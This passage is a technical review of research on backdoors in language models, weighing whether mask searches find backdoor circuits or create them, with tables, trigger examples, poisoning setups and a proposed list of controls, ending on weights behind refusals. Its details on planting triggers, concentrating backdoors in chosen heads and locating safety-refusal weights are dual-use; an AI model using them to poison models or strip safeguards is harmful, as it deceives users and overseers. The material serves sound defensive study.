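The middle three columns also make the methods look more effective than they are. On Llama 3.1, the methods reduced the coding score from 49% to 2%, 1% and 12% respectively, so some of the drop in ASR probably occurred because the models could no longer write a useful answer, harmful or otherwise. PURE and the gradient-based method did much less damage to BERT, where they only had to preserve the model's ability to choose between two labels.

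An attacker who controls training can also choose which heads the backdoor uses. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a training loss term that makes several chosen heads concentrate on the trigger. It made almost all the tested attacks more effective at nearly every poisoning rate. A backdoor found in a handful of heads may therefore reflect the attacker's method more than where backdoors form in ordinary training.

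Backdoors planted before a model learns its final task may be harder to separate from the rest of the model. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) put backdoors into general-purpose language models that users would later fine-tune. When it tested Fine-Pruning as a defense, pruning heavily enough to severely weaken the triggers also severely damaged the model's ordinary performance.

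## Backdoor circuits found with learned masks

*SafeSeek* makes the strongest claim so far that a backdoor in a language model has its own dedicated neurons. Deleting 0.42% of the neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.4%, with almost no loss in performance on maths problems. A different set, about 1.7% of the neurons, could run the backdoor on its own.

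The paper concludes that the backdoor circuit is separate from the model's general abilities, but in its results, nearly all of the 1.7% lies inside the subnetwork that does the ordinary task. The backdoors were also learned in brief fine-tuning, and studies of a model that learned its backdoors in pre-training found much more sharing.

### Training a mask by gradient descent

Like several of the defences for image classifiers, *SafeSeek* learns its masks by gradient descent. Its masks are strictly binary, however, so they never just weaken a unit. Each unit gets one trainable number, z:

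m = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and m̂ = 1 if m > 0.5, otherwise 0.

The model multiplies the unit's output by m̂. A small change in z usually doesn't change m̂. The gradient is then zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move z.

The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using m̂ to compute the model's output and m to compute the gradient. The mask value is m + sg(m̂ − m), where sg makes the software treat m̂ − m as a constant. *SafeSeek* starts every z at 0.2, which gives m = 0.55 and keeps the unit. If deleting the unit seems likely to reduce the loss, training lowers z. At z = −0.1, m is 0.475 and the unit is removed, though later steps can restore it.

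Without the estimator, the mask removed only 0.10% of the neurons, but ASR and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both fell to zero. MMLU accuracy fell to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. ASR was low because the model was broken, as it was when DeCNIP's neurons were deleted outright.

A "neuron" here is one output of any weight matrix in a layer's attention or MLP parts. If the masks cover all seven matrices in each layer, they cover about 1.4 million neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.42% of them is about 5,800.

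### Two masks on one model

*SafeSeek* trains two masks together. One defines a clean subnetwork, G, and the other a backdoor circuit, C. Let F be the full backdoored model, x an ordinary prompt, T(x) the same prompt with the trigger, y the attacker's output, and ℓ a measure of the difference between two outputs. The training objective adds three losses, each averaged or summed over the relevant examples or neurons:

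- Clean subnetwork: ℓ(G(x), F(x)) + ℓ(G(T(x)), F(x)). G should give the model's ordinary answer whether or not the trigger is present.
- Backdoor circuit: ℓ(C(T(x)), y) − ℓ(C(x), F(x)). C should give the attacker's output when the trigger is present, and should get ordinary prompts wrong.
- Size and overlap: Σ [g·c + 0.5(1 − g) + 5c], where g and c are a neuron's values in the two masks. This charges for sharing a neuron, for deleting it from G, and most heavily for including it in C.

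Training requires the trigger, the attacker's output and 100 examples. A defender with the same information could instead fine-tune the model to answer triggered prompts correctly, so the method is a tool for studying a known backdoor.

The minus sign in the circuit's loss rewards low clean accuracy, which Chen and colleagues' pruning did not reward. The circuit's failure on ordinary prompts is therefore not evidence that its neurons are useless for those prompts.

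### What the masks removed

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each backdoor came from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute and adds a small correction to each weight matrix.

A nonsense Latin phrase at the start of a prompt produced a fixed refusal. The letters "cf" at a random position produced harmful answers, and rewriting a news story as poetry made the model misclassify it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on datasets that were not used to plant the backdoor or train the masks. Cells with two figures show the score before and after deletion.

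| Model and backdoor | Neurons deleted | ASR on new data | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100%, 0.4% | 72.5%, 72.0% | 68.8%, 67.2% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 96.1%, 5.5% | 72.6%, 70.9% | 69.4%, 67.9% |
| Llama, poetry | 0.14% | 100%, 30.1% | 73.8%, 73.3% | 69.7%, 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 99.6%, 5.5% | 80.3%, 86.3% | 75.5%, 75.7% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 89.5%, 6.3% | 86.1%, 82.8% | 76.1%, 74.6% |
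| Qwen, poetry | 0.08% | 100%, 6.6% | 88.9%, 86.5% | 77.2%, 76.3% |

The poetry backdoor on Llama was the hardest to remove. Its ASR was still 15.2% on the kind of news stories used to learn the masks and 30.1% on stories from another source. The 100 examples may not have covered enough of the forms a poetic style can take, although the same trigger left an ASR of only 6.6% on Qwen. Some of the remaining errors may also be ordinary mistakes on stories that are harder to classify when written as poems.

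The deleted neurons were necessary for the Llama refusal backdoor and nearly separate from those used for normal behavior. The losses on MMLU were small but larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.4 points, especially the 3.3-point loss for poetry. On ordinary prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, word overlap with a reference answer also fell from 80.2% to 72.1%.

On triggered prompts, however, that word-overlap score rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, so the repaired model wasn't just refusing in different words. The original model scored 50.1% before poisoning.

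In the refusal experiment, poisoned fine-tuning lowered Qwen's maths score from 90.0% to 80.3%, and deleting 0.18% of the neurons raised it to 86.3%. At least some of the deleted neurons had apparently been interfering with general ability as well as running the backdoor. Deleting the same neurons from the original, unpoisoned model would show whether they were spare before the poisoning or already contributed to its performance.

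### Does the circuit avoid the clean task?

In the Llama refusal experiment, the backdoor circuit kept 1.7% of the model's neurons, and practically all of them were also in the clean subnetwork. *SafeSeek* reports a sparsity of 98.30% for the overlap and takes this as evidence that the two barely overlap, but that sparsity is a share of the whole model, so the overlap contains 1.70% of all neurons.

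A random circuit of the same size would overlap with the clean subnetwork about as much. The clean subnetwork keeps 99.58% of the neurons, so the expected overlap is 1.7% × 99.58% = 1.69% of all neurons. Even a circuit that included every deleted neuron would have three quarters of its neurons inside the clean subnetwork, because the circuit contains 1.7% of all neurons and only 0.42% were deleted.

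The appendix gives only a range of overlaps for the other backdoors. The lowest and highest values in that range can be matched to the two poetry circuits because no other circuit is the right size.

| Model and backdoor | Circuit | Overlap with clean subnetwork | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 1.7% | 1.70% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, refusal | 6.8% | 6.75% | 6.79% |
| Llama, poetry | 8.9% | 8.82% | 8.89% |
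| Qwen, poetry | 1.2% | 1.15% | 1.20% |

The small gaps in the lower rows may come from rounding. For the Llama poetry backdoor, the circuit's sparsity is 91.1% and the overlap's is 91.18%, so the first figure looks like the second with its last digit cut off. If the circuit's sparsity was instead rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, at least a sixth of the deleted neurons were in that circuit, about twice the share expected by chance. Either way, more than nine tenths of every circuit in the table lies inside the clean subnetwork.

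The training objective makes this more surprising. Once a neuron is in the circuit, the penalty for keeping it in the clean subnetwork is up to 1, while the penalty for deleting it is 0.5. Training should therefore have pushed many circuit neurons out of the clean subnetwork unless they were needed for the clean task. But this pressure is weak for neurons only just inside the circuit, so it may not have had much effect.

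A neuron's presence in the clean subnetwork doesn't prove that the clean task uses it, since that subnetwork keeps almost everything. Deleting the circuit's 1.7% and measuring general ability would test this directly. *SafeSeek* reports the effects of deleting the 0.42%, and treats that set as if it were the circuit.

In the paper, retraining only the circuit's neurons on clean data reduced the attack success rate to zero, as LoRA retraining did. Retraining a random 2% of neurons would be a useful comparison, because it might work too.

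### Why the necessary neurons aren't the sufficient ones

Deleting 5,800 neurons disables a backdoor even though nearly all the neurons that can run it alone remain. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses when the summed output of three groups of neurons is above zero. The ordinary neurons contribute −2 on any prompt, which favours an answer. Group C contributes 1 and group R contributes 2.5 when the trigger is present, and nothing otherwise.

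| Neurons present | Sum on a triggered prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5 | Refusal |
| All except R | 1 − 2 = −1 | Answer |
| All except C | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | Refusal |
| C alone | 1 | Refusal |

R is necessary because the ordinary neurons outweigh C without it. C is sufficient when isolated, since the ordinary neurons that would counteract it have been removed. R and C share no neurons, and C remains intact in the repaired model.

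Another possible explanation is that the circuit shares some of the neurons deleted in the Llama refusal experiment. With normal rounding, the overlap could be up to 13% of the deleted neurons, or about 760. These might be the ones that recognise the trigger, so removing them would disable the circuit too. Running the circuit without them would distinguish the two explanations.

The necessary set isn't unique either, and the one found depends on the unit being masked. When *SafeSeek* masked whole attention heads on Llama, deleting 3.61% of the heads and no MLP neurons reduced the refusal backdoor's ASR to 14.4% on new data and left the maths score intact.

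### Locating heads by causal tests

Before *SafeSeek*, several of the same researchers looked for backdoor heads without training a mask. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, also used rank-16 LoRA on 1,000 examples, with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their method tests one head at a time:

1. Average the head's output over many triggered prompts, at the last position in the text.
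2. Run the model on an ordinary prompt, replacing that head's output with the average.
3. Measure how much more likely the attacker's output becomes.

For an output y of n tokens, the effect is

P(y | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n).

The power 1/n turns the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token, so long outputs don't automatically score lower. One late head in Llama 2 raised this probability by about 20 percentage points. Yu and colleagues then set the highest-ranked heads' outputs to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

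| Model and backdoor | No heads deleted | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, harmful answers | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper's abstract says that deleting about 3% of heads cuts ASR by over 90%, and the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats this claim. The claim holds for two of the six cases. Ranking heads separately may miss combinations that matter, which a learned mask can find because it adjusts all the heads at once. But the papers used different models and triggers, so their results don't isolate the effect of the method.

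Yu and colleagues got stronger results with a "backdoor vector", the sum of the top 32 heads' average outputs. Adding it to the activations at the best layer produced the attacker's output on 27% to 100% of ordinary prompts, depending on the backdoor. Vectors from random heads never exceeded 7%. This is good evidence that the top heads carry a signal that can activate the backdoor, but not that they do nothing else.

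An outside replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that even the modest results for the refusal backdoor were misleading. Deleting 32 attention heads from Llama 2 lowered the attack success rate to about 65% on new prompts, but that metric counted only one exact sentence. Many of the other answers were also refusals, such as "We are sorry", and when these were counted, the model still refused about 99% of the time.

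Deleting heads also worsened answers to ordinary prompts, and on Qwen2.5 this began after only two were deleted. Subtracting the backdoor vector helped more than deleting heads. By the usual measure, it removed 95% of the backdoor on Llama 2 and 75% on Qwen2.5, but counting how many good answers came back, as the replication did, gave 46% and 28%.

### Backdoors learned during pre-training

The Gaperon models' developers, by contrast, planted harmless triggers during pre-training. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and another three make them continue it in German.

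Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter version in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the trigger with noise, then used activation patching to measure how much of the preference for French each component could restore.

In the early layers, many attention heads move information about the trigger to the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to recognise French mostly fail to detect. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

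The trigger's entire effect passes through that last position, so corrupting the activations there at any layer disables the trigger. It also damages the model's other abilities, because the model needs the same position to predict the next word of any text.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* measured the overlap between the ten most important heads for a trigger and the ten most important for ordinary use of the same language. Across three model sizes, the Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined) was 0.18 to 0.43, which means the sets had three to six heads in common. Chance would give an index below 0.01, so this overlap, unlike the one in *SafeSeek*, is far above chance.

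Heads and neurons may be the wrong units to search, because a direction in the activations can be specific to the trigger even if every neuron contributes to it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

Some directions detected the French trigger perfectly. In the best case at layer 15, deleting selected directions reduced the rate of French output by 79 percentage points. But accurate detection did not guarantee control over the output language. With autoencoders trained on ordinary data, the best French and German directions detected their triggers equally well, both scoring 0.946 out of 1. Adding a single direction to ordinary prompts produced French up to 95% of the time, but German only up to 7%. Antoun and colleagues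 suggest that the difference arises because the models saw so little German in training.

### Does low-rank fine-tuning decide the result in advance?

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, together they have about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In one sense, the backdoor's location is known before the search begins, because the whole backdoor is in the corrections. Subtracting them restores the original model, which had an ASR of zero.

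But the low-rank correction BA can change all 16.8 million weights, so it isn't necessarily sparse. It reduces the input to 16 numbers, Ax, and every neuron can use any weighted sum of them. The rank limits how many directions the backdoor can use in each matrix, but not how many neurons, so it doesn't guarantee that deleting 0.42% of the neurons will work.

It probably matters more that the fine-tuning was narrow. Llama and Qwen had already learned what the benchmarks test, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples then added a trigger and a response. A good clean model was very close to the backdoored one, so a mask only had to disrupt a recent addition. Gaperon learned its triggers together with much of its language ability, so subtracting a correction can't recover a clean version.

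Lelle (2026) varied the LoRA rank in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. In a small Qwen model trained to recognise malicious prompts, 25 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was 95% to 97% throughout. A higher rank made the backdoor easier to learn, but the largest weight changes were in the MLP's W_gate matrices at all three ranks.

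Those large changes were an imperfect guide to the cause. At rank 16, intervening on the MLPs' output matrix, W_out, in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. The same intervention on W_gate reduced it to 10%, and one on the attention heads' value matrices had little effect. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) had also found MLPs to be the most important part of the mechanism. Yu and colleagues tested only heads, so their method would have missed the MLPs' role.

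None of these comparisons separates the effect of LoRA from the effect of the backdoor behaviour. Switching to French uses an ability that Gaperon already has, while a fixed refusal is one memorised sentence. A fair test would be to plant the same backdoor in separate models using LoRA at several ranks, full fine-tuning, and pre-training, then train masks the same way on each model and compare how much general ability is lost when the backdoor is removed.

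## Whether pruning finds backdoor circuits or makes them

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Researchers have turned networks with random weights into good image classifiers by deleting some of the weights. So finding a small subnetwork that runs a backdoor is, by itself, weak evidence that the original network had a backdoor circuit, because the search may have created the circuit.

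Pruning is most likely to create a backdoor circuit when the mask is trained on triggered examples, because the search can select any combination of parts that produces the attacker's output. Magnitude pruning has much less freedom because it keeps the largest weights and ignores the trigger, but retraining between rounds can teach the surviving weights the backdoor. Running the same search on a clean network would help show whether pruning found the circuit or created it, but few studies of backdoor circuits have done this.

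### Masks that make random networks work

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, used the results to make pruning masks, and applied these to the networks' original random weights without further training. An untrained network classifies handwritten digits with about 10% accuracy, and a random mask doesn't improve it. A mask that kept the weights that were largest after training raised accuracy to nearly 40%. A mask that favoured large weights that had also kept their sign during training raised it to about 80%.

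"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" argues that "masking is training". A weight that ends up small has often been moving towards zero, so deleting it pushes it further in the same direction. The paper tests this by pruning networks and retraining them with some of the pruned weights frozen at their starting values instead of at zero. Networks did well when only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero were set to zero. They did worse when only those that had moved away from zero were set to zero than when the same number were zeroed at random.

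They then trained masks directly by gradient descent, with the weights still frozen. The table gives their best results when every weight in a layer had the same size and kept only its random sign. For the learned masks, they also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

| Task and network | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
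| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet. Their method works as follows.

1. Freeze every weight at its random value and give it a score.
2. In each layer, use only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30%.
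3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, including those of unused weights, so that a deleted weight can return.

Pruning a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights left a subnetwork of 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The random weights had equal magnitudes within each layer. With ordinary random weights, accuracy was 68%.

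Step 3 relies on the straight-through estimator, which *SafeSeek* also uses to find backdoor circuits. The two search methods are closely related, and one of them found an image classifier inside an untrained network.

The accuracy of these subnetworks depended on how many possible masks there were to search. On CIFAR-10 it was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. Widening the network also helped, even when the number of surviving weights stayed the same. Backdoor tickets keep only about one weight in 2,000, so these results don't carry over to them directly.

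### Why a random network contains so many others

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that good subnetworks must exist if the random network is big enough. Take any target network F with l layers and weights below a certain size. Let G be a network with 2l layers and random weights between −1 and 1. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask that turns it into a network G̃ with

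|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

The required width of G grows only polynomially with the size of F and with 1/ε. G̃ retains as many weights as F has, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose F has a weight of 0.6 and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. In G, a path through one extra neuron multiplies the input by two random weights. The mask has to keep a path with two positive weights whose product is between 0.55 and 0.65. About one path in 78 qualifies, so if G has 500 paths, the chance that none works is about 0.2%. These neurons output zero when their input is negative, so negative inputs need another path, with two negative weights. The mask deletes all the other paths, and the proof repeats the process for the next weight.

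If a network of modest size can recognise a trigger, a large enough network with random weights almost certainly contains a subnetwork that responds to it, even though nobody planted a backdoor and the network never saw the trigger. So the existence of such a subnetwork doesn't distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one.

Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork mask for every set of inputs. In experiments on digits and photographs, gradient descent often finds a good one anyway.

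Masks that delete whole neurons are more limited. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer, such masks can do no more than training the output weights alone, which isn't enough to imitate even a single ordinary neuron efficiently. This result doesn't rule out the possibility that *SafeSeek*'s neuron masks create backdoors, because its models are deep and already trained. They can already recognise phrases and refuse requests, so the mask would only have to connect those abilities. Earlier researchers had taught a trained ImageNet classifier new tasks by learning only a mask, and others had used masks in place of fine-tuning for language models.

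### How much a mask can store

A count of bits gives an upper limit on what a search could write into a mask. There are about 2^1,670 ways to choose 135 weights out of 270,000, roughly the number left in Chen and colleagues' ticket. Naming one of these choices takes

log₂ (270,000 choose 135) ≈ 1,670 bits,

or about 12 bits for each surviving weight. A trigger patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 8 bits per colour, takes 25 × 3 × 8 = 600 bits. A free search could in principle record the whole patch in the mask and have over 1,000 bits left.

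To detect the patch, the surviving weights have to do the right arithmetic as well as record the patch. But they don't need an exact copy. Detecting an unusual colour in the upper right corner may be enough, and that takes far fewer bits.

Learned masks on language models can encode much more information. *SafeSeek*'s circuit for the refusal backdoor on Llama keeps 1.7% of about 1.4 million neurons, and specifying which neurons to keep takes about 174,000 bits. The trigger, a Latin-sounding phrase of 31 characters, takes 248 bits as plain text. The circuit's size is therefore no reason to think that the link between the phrase and the refusal came from the model rather than the mask.

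One remedy is to give the mask fewer bits. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used learned masks to find out which grammatical information BERT contains. In their most restricted version, each mask value kept or deleted an entire weight matrix. BERT has 72 of these matrices, so the mask had only 72 bits, yet accuracy was still high for labelling parts of speech and for working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. A small added network, the usual tool for this job, did much worse with about 20,000 bits. (Both methods also trained an output layer, which the count leaves out.)

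A 72-bit mask can't encode a 600-bit patch, although it could bias the model toward a crude cue. If deleting a few large blocks isolated a backdoor, most of the backdoor must already have been in the model.

### What a random model can do with the same mask

Cao and colleagues also ran their search on two models that couldn't contain the grammatical information. In the first, they replaced BERT's trained layers with random ones but kept its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. In the second, they randomised the embeddings too. The table gives the score of the subnetwork found in each model, on each task's standard measure.

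| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependencies between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The last two columns show that a subnetwork of random layers came within six points of the 93.4 for parts of speech, so that score is weak evidence that BERT's layers contain a circuit for them. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the trained embeddings and the output layer could account for most of the score. The gap of more than 30 points for dependencies is much better evidence, because that task requires combining information from several words.

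A backdoor with a one-word trigger may resemble the parts-of-speech task, since recognising the trigger only requires identifying one word. A circuit for a backdoor triggered by a writing style would be harder to create by pruning, so finding a small one should be stronger evidence that the network already contained it.

The subnetworks found in the random models spread evenly across the layers, while those from trained BERT concentrated in particular layers, with lower layers for parts of speech and higher layers for names. So a backdoor circuit that sits in a few layers is more convincing if the same search on a clean model finds a subnetwork spread across the layers.

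### Why magnitude pruning is harder to fool

Given a trained network and a sparsity, magnitude pruning produces one mask without using the trigger. It doesn't search through 2^1,670 masks for one with a high attack success rate. If a network keeps its backdoor after a single round of magnitude pruning and no retraining, the backdoor must already have been in the weights. This is the best reply to the worry that choosing a mask creates the backdoor, and it applies to the milder pruning that Liu and colleagues did without retraining.

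Random masks failed in Zhou and colleagues' digit classifiers, which gives some further support. They also failed in Chen and colleagues' search for tickets, though this is weaker evidence.

The reply is weaker for Chen and colleagues' own tickets because their procedure repeatedly retrains the network on poisoned data and makes a new mask in every round. A mask made by ranking weights can carry over much of what the network learned in training, as the untrained digit classifiers showed.

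Chen and colleagues conclude from the ticket's fragility that the backdoor is "mostly encoded by the sparse pattern". That inference seems backwards, since the extra training steps that weakened the backdoor left the mask unchanged. A better test would follow Zhou and colleagues by applying the final mask to the weights from epoch 3 and measuring the attack success rate before any more training.

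### Retraining can shrink a circuit

Repeated pruning and retraining can make a circuit much smaller. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this deliberately to make language models easier to study. It alternates between cutting connections and "healing" the model with further training, then runs the same circuit search on the original and altered models at the same accuracy. Across eight models, the circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to became a median of 16 times easier to localise, while the circuit for completing a function's documentation became two times easier.

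Accuracy depended on both pruning gradually and choosing which components to keep. For the smallest circuits, with at most 16 connections, gradual pruning kept accuracy at 96.5%. Pruning to the same size in five cuts lowered it to 45.0%, and doing so in one cut lowered it to 2.6%, even with up to 2,000 healing steps after each cut. A random mask of that size gave 0.1%. Swapping the chosen attention heads for others in the same layer left 30 of the 32 circuits no better than chance.

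The condensed circuits are real by these tests, since they depend on particular heads and random heads don't work in their place. But they are circuits of the altered model, and the original model needed many more connections to produce the same behaviour. A backdoor ticket could likewise pass the random-mask test and still be weak evidence of how compact the backdoor was in the network the attacker delivered.

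The pruning rule affects the size of the circuit found, even without retraining. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 31, then searched for the smallest set of neurons that could still do this. When the computation was spread over many neurons, greedy pruning, which chooses the next neuron to delete anew at each step, found far smaller circuits than magnitude pruning. Those neurons had outgoing weights of nearly equal size, so weight size didn't indicate which neurons the network needed. One training method that spreads the computation out enlarged the circuit 2.4 times as measured by greedy pruning and 12 times as measured by magnitude pruning.

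However, the training methods ranked in the same order under both rules and in all five runs. Finding that a backdoor uses 1.7% of the neurons may therefore mean little unless the same search is also run on a made-up backdoor for comparison. If the real backdoor uses a tenth as many neurons as the made-up one, that could mean a good deal.

### More than one circuit can do the job

Even if a search only finds circuits already in the model, the circuit it finds may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The cats-and-dogs network from the first section is an example, because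 neuron A and neuron B can each run its backdoor alone.

In large models, nobody can check every candidate circuit, so the result depends on the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared two popular methods on the Pythia language models. ACDC tries deleting each connection in turn and leaves it out if the model's output hardly changes. Its circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. At the same circuit size, a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients recovered only 2% to 15% in all but the smaller models.

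A network may already contain redundant routes from the trigger to the answer, so finding several circuits doesn't mean that the search created them. But it does undermine claims about where the backdoor is located. If one search finds a circuit in the middle layers, another may find an equally good one elsewhere.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests of the usual claims about circuits. The tests assess how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how localised the behaviour is, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Of six published circuits, those that researchers had written into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

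Backdoor researchers could also test mask searches on hand-built examples. The attack described earlier that overwrites a narrow chain of neurons in an image classifier creates a backdoor whose exact location is known. If a mask search can't recover that chain, researchers shouldn't trust it to locate a backdoor learned from poisoned data.

How a search deletes components also matters. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that a mask trained by setting components to zero "might simply learn a new solution". The rest of the model may behave differently because zeros are unlike anything it normally receives. The paper instead replaces each deleted component's output with the output it would have had on a slightly altered prompt. For a backdoor, the obvious altered prompt is the same one without the trigger. The rest of the model then receives ordinary values,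 and the mask has to keep the components that carry information about the trigger. Because the mask is still learned, it would also need testing on a clean model.

### Models that are sparse from the start

Another way round the problem is to train models with few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to be zero throughout training. Pruning then found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting only a circuit's components severely damaged the behaviour, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

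*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could describe and check the individual roles of a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. This makes it easier to verify a circuit without relying on the search that found it, because researchers can inspect what each connection does.

Poisoning such a model would be a useful experiment. If the trigger's path ran through a few readable connections that ordinary text never used, that would be strong evidence of a separate backdoor. The result might not apply to dense models, because the pressure to use few weights might itself separate the backdoor from the main task or force the two to share weights. The 2025 paper also describes "bridges", simple conversions between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. These might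 make it possible to check findings from the sparse model in the dense one.

### Checks for a claimed backdoor circuit

Each of the ways in which pruning can mislead suggests a control.

- **Run the same search on a clean network.** It should have the same starting weights and training data, without the poison. If the search finds an equally small circuit linking the trigger to the attacker's answer, then the backdoored network's circuit is no evidence of a backdoor.
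- **Search for a trigger that was never trained in.** This uses the backdoored network itself, with an unrelated trigger and the same target answer. The trigger should have nothing in common with the real one, since Li and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can work too.
- **Compare with random masks that keep the same number of units in every layer.** Matching only the total isn't enough, because a random mask can empty a small layer and disconnect the network.
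- **Report how often the network gives the target answer without the trigger.** A high ASR alone could come from a constant answer.
- **Repeat the search with different random seeds and compare the masks.** Units that appear every time are better candidates than those that appear once, provided that the overlap is greater than chance.
- **Leave the weights alone.** If the procedure requires retraining, measure the pruned network before it starts.
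- **Test removal as well as isolation, on the same set of parameters.** Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

The results of the first two controls should usually be a matter of degree. If the search needs 1.7% of the neurons for the real trigger but 20% for an invented one, the model probably already contained most of the backdoor circuit. If it needs 1.7% for both, the mask probably created most of the circuit.

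In Chen and colleagues' two failures on clean data, their method apparently picked out a false peak in ASR. If ASR really did rise in those runs, pruning made a patch look like a working trigger in a network that had never been trained on it.

The table shows which controls three of the main studies ran, counting only the pruning experiments for *ToxScreen*. Two of the controls missing from those experiments would be easy to add, because the benchmark already includes the clean models and *ToxScreen* tested about 24,000 random tokens as triggers on unpruned models.

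| Control | Chen and colleagues | *SafeSeek* | *ToxScreen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same search on a clean network | Yes | No | No |
| Trigger never trained in | No | No | No |
| Random masks, matched by layer | Random masks, matching not stated | No | Random deletion of single weights |
| Target rate without the trigger | No | Yes | Before pruning only |
| Repeated searches, masks compared | Ten runs, masks not compared | No | No |
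| No retraining | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation and removal | Isolation only | Both, on different sets of neurons | Removal only |

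## What planted backdoors show about other hidden behaviours

An auditor checking a large model would like to find harmful behaviour that no test has brought out, and ideally to locate the weights behind it. Research on planted backdoors gives some reason to hope that this is possible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A planted backdoor depends on a small part of the model.
2. Other behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusing harmful requests, also depend on small parts.
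3. So a harmful behaviour that nobody has seen probably depends on a small part too.
4. An auditor can find that part by searching the weights.

The evidence on refusals is fairly good. It is much weaker support for conclusions about unseen behaviours, because researchers could produce both the backdoors and the refusals at will while they searched for them. Sparsity also does not guarantee detection in general, since a 2026 theorem shows that a backdoor can follow a sparse pattern in the weights and still be practically impossible to detect.

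### Refusals also depend on a small part of the model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight w with SNIP, one of the measures that Chen and colleagues used to choose masks:

|w · ∂loss/∂w|.

They scored each weight twice, once on harmful requests that the model had refused and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

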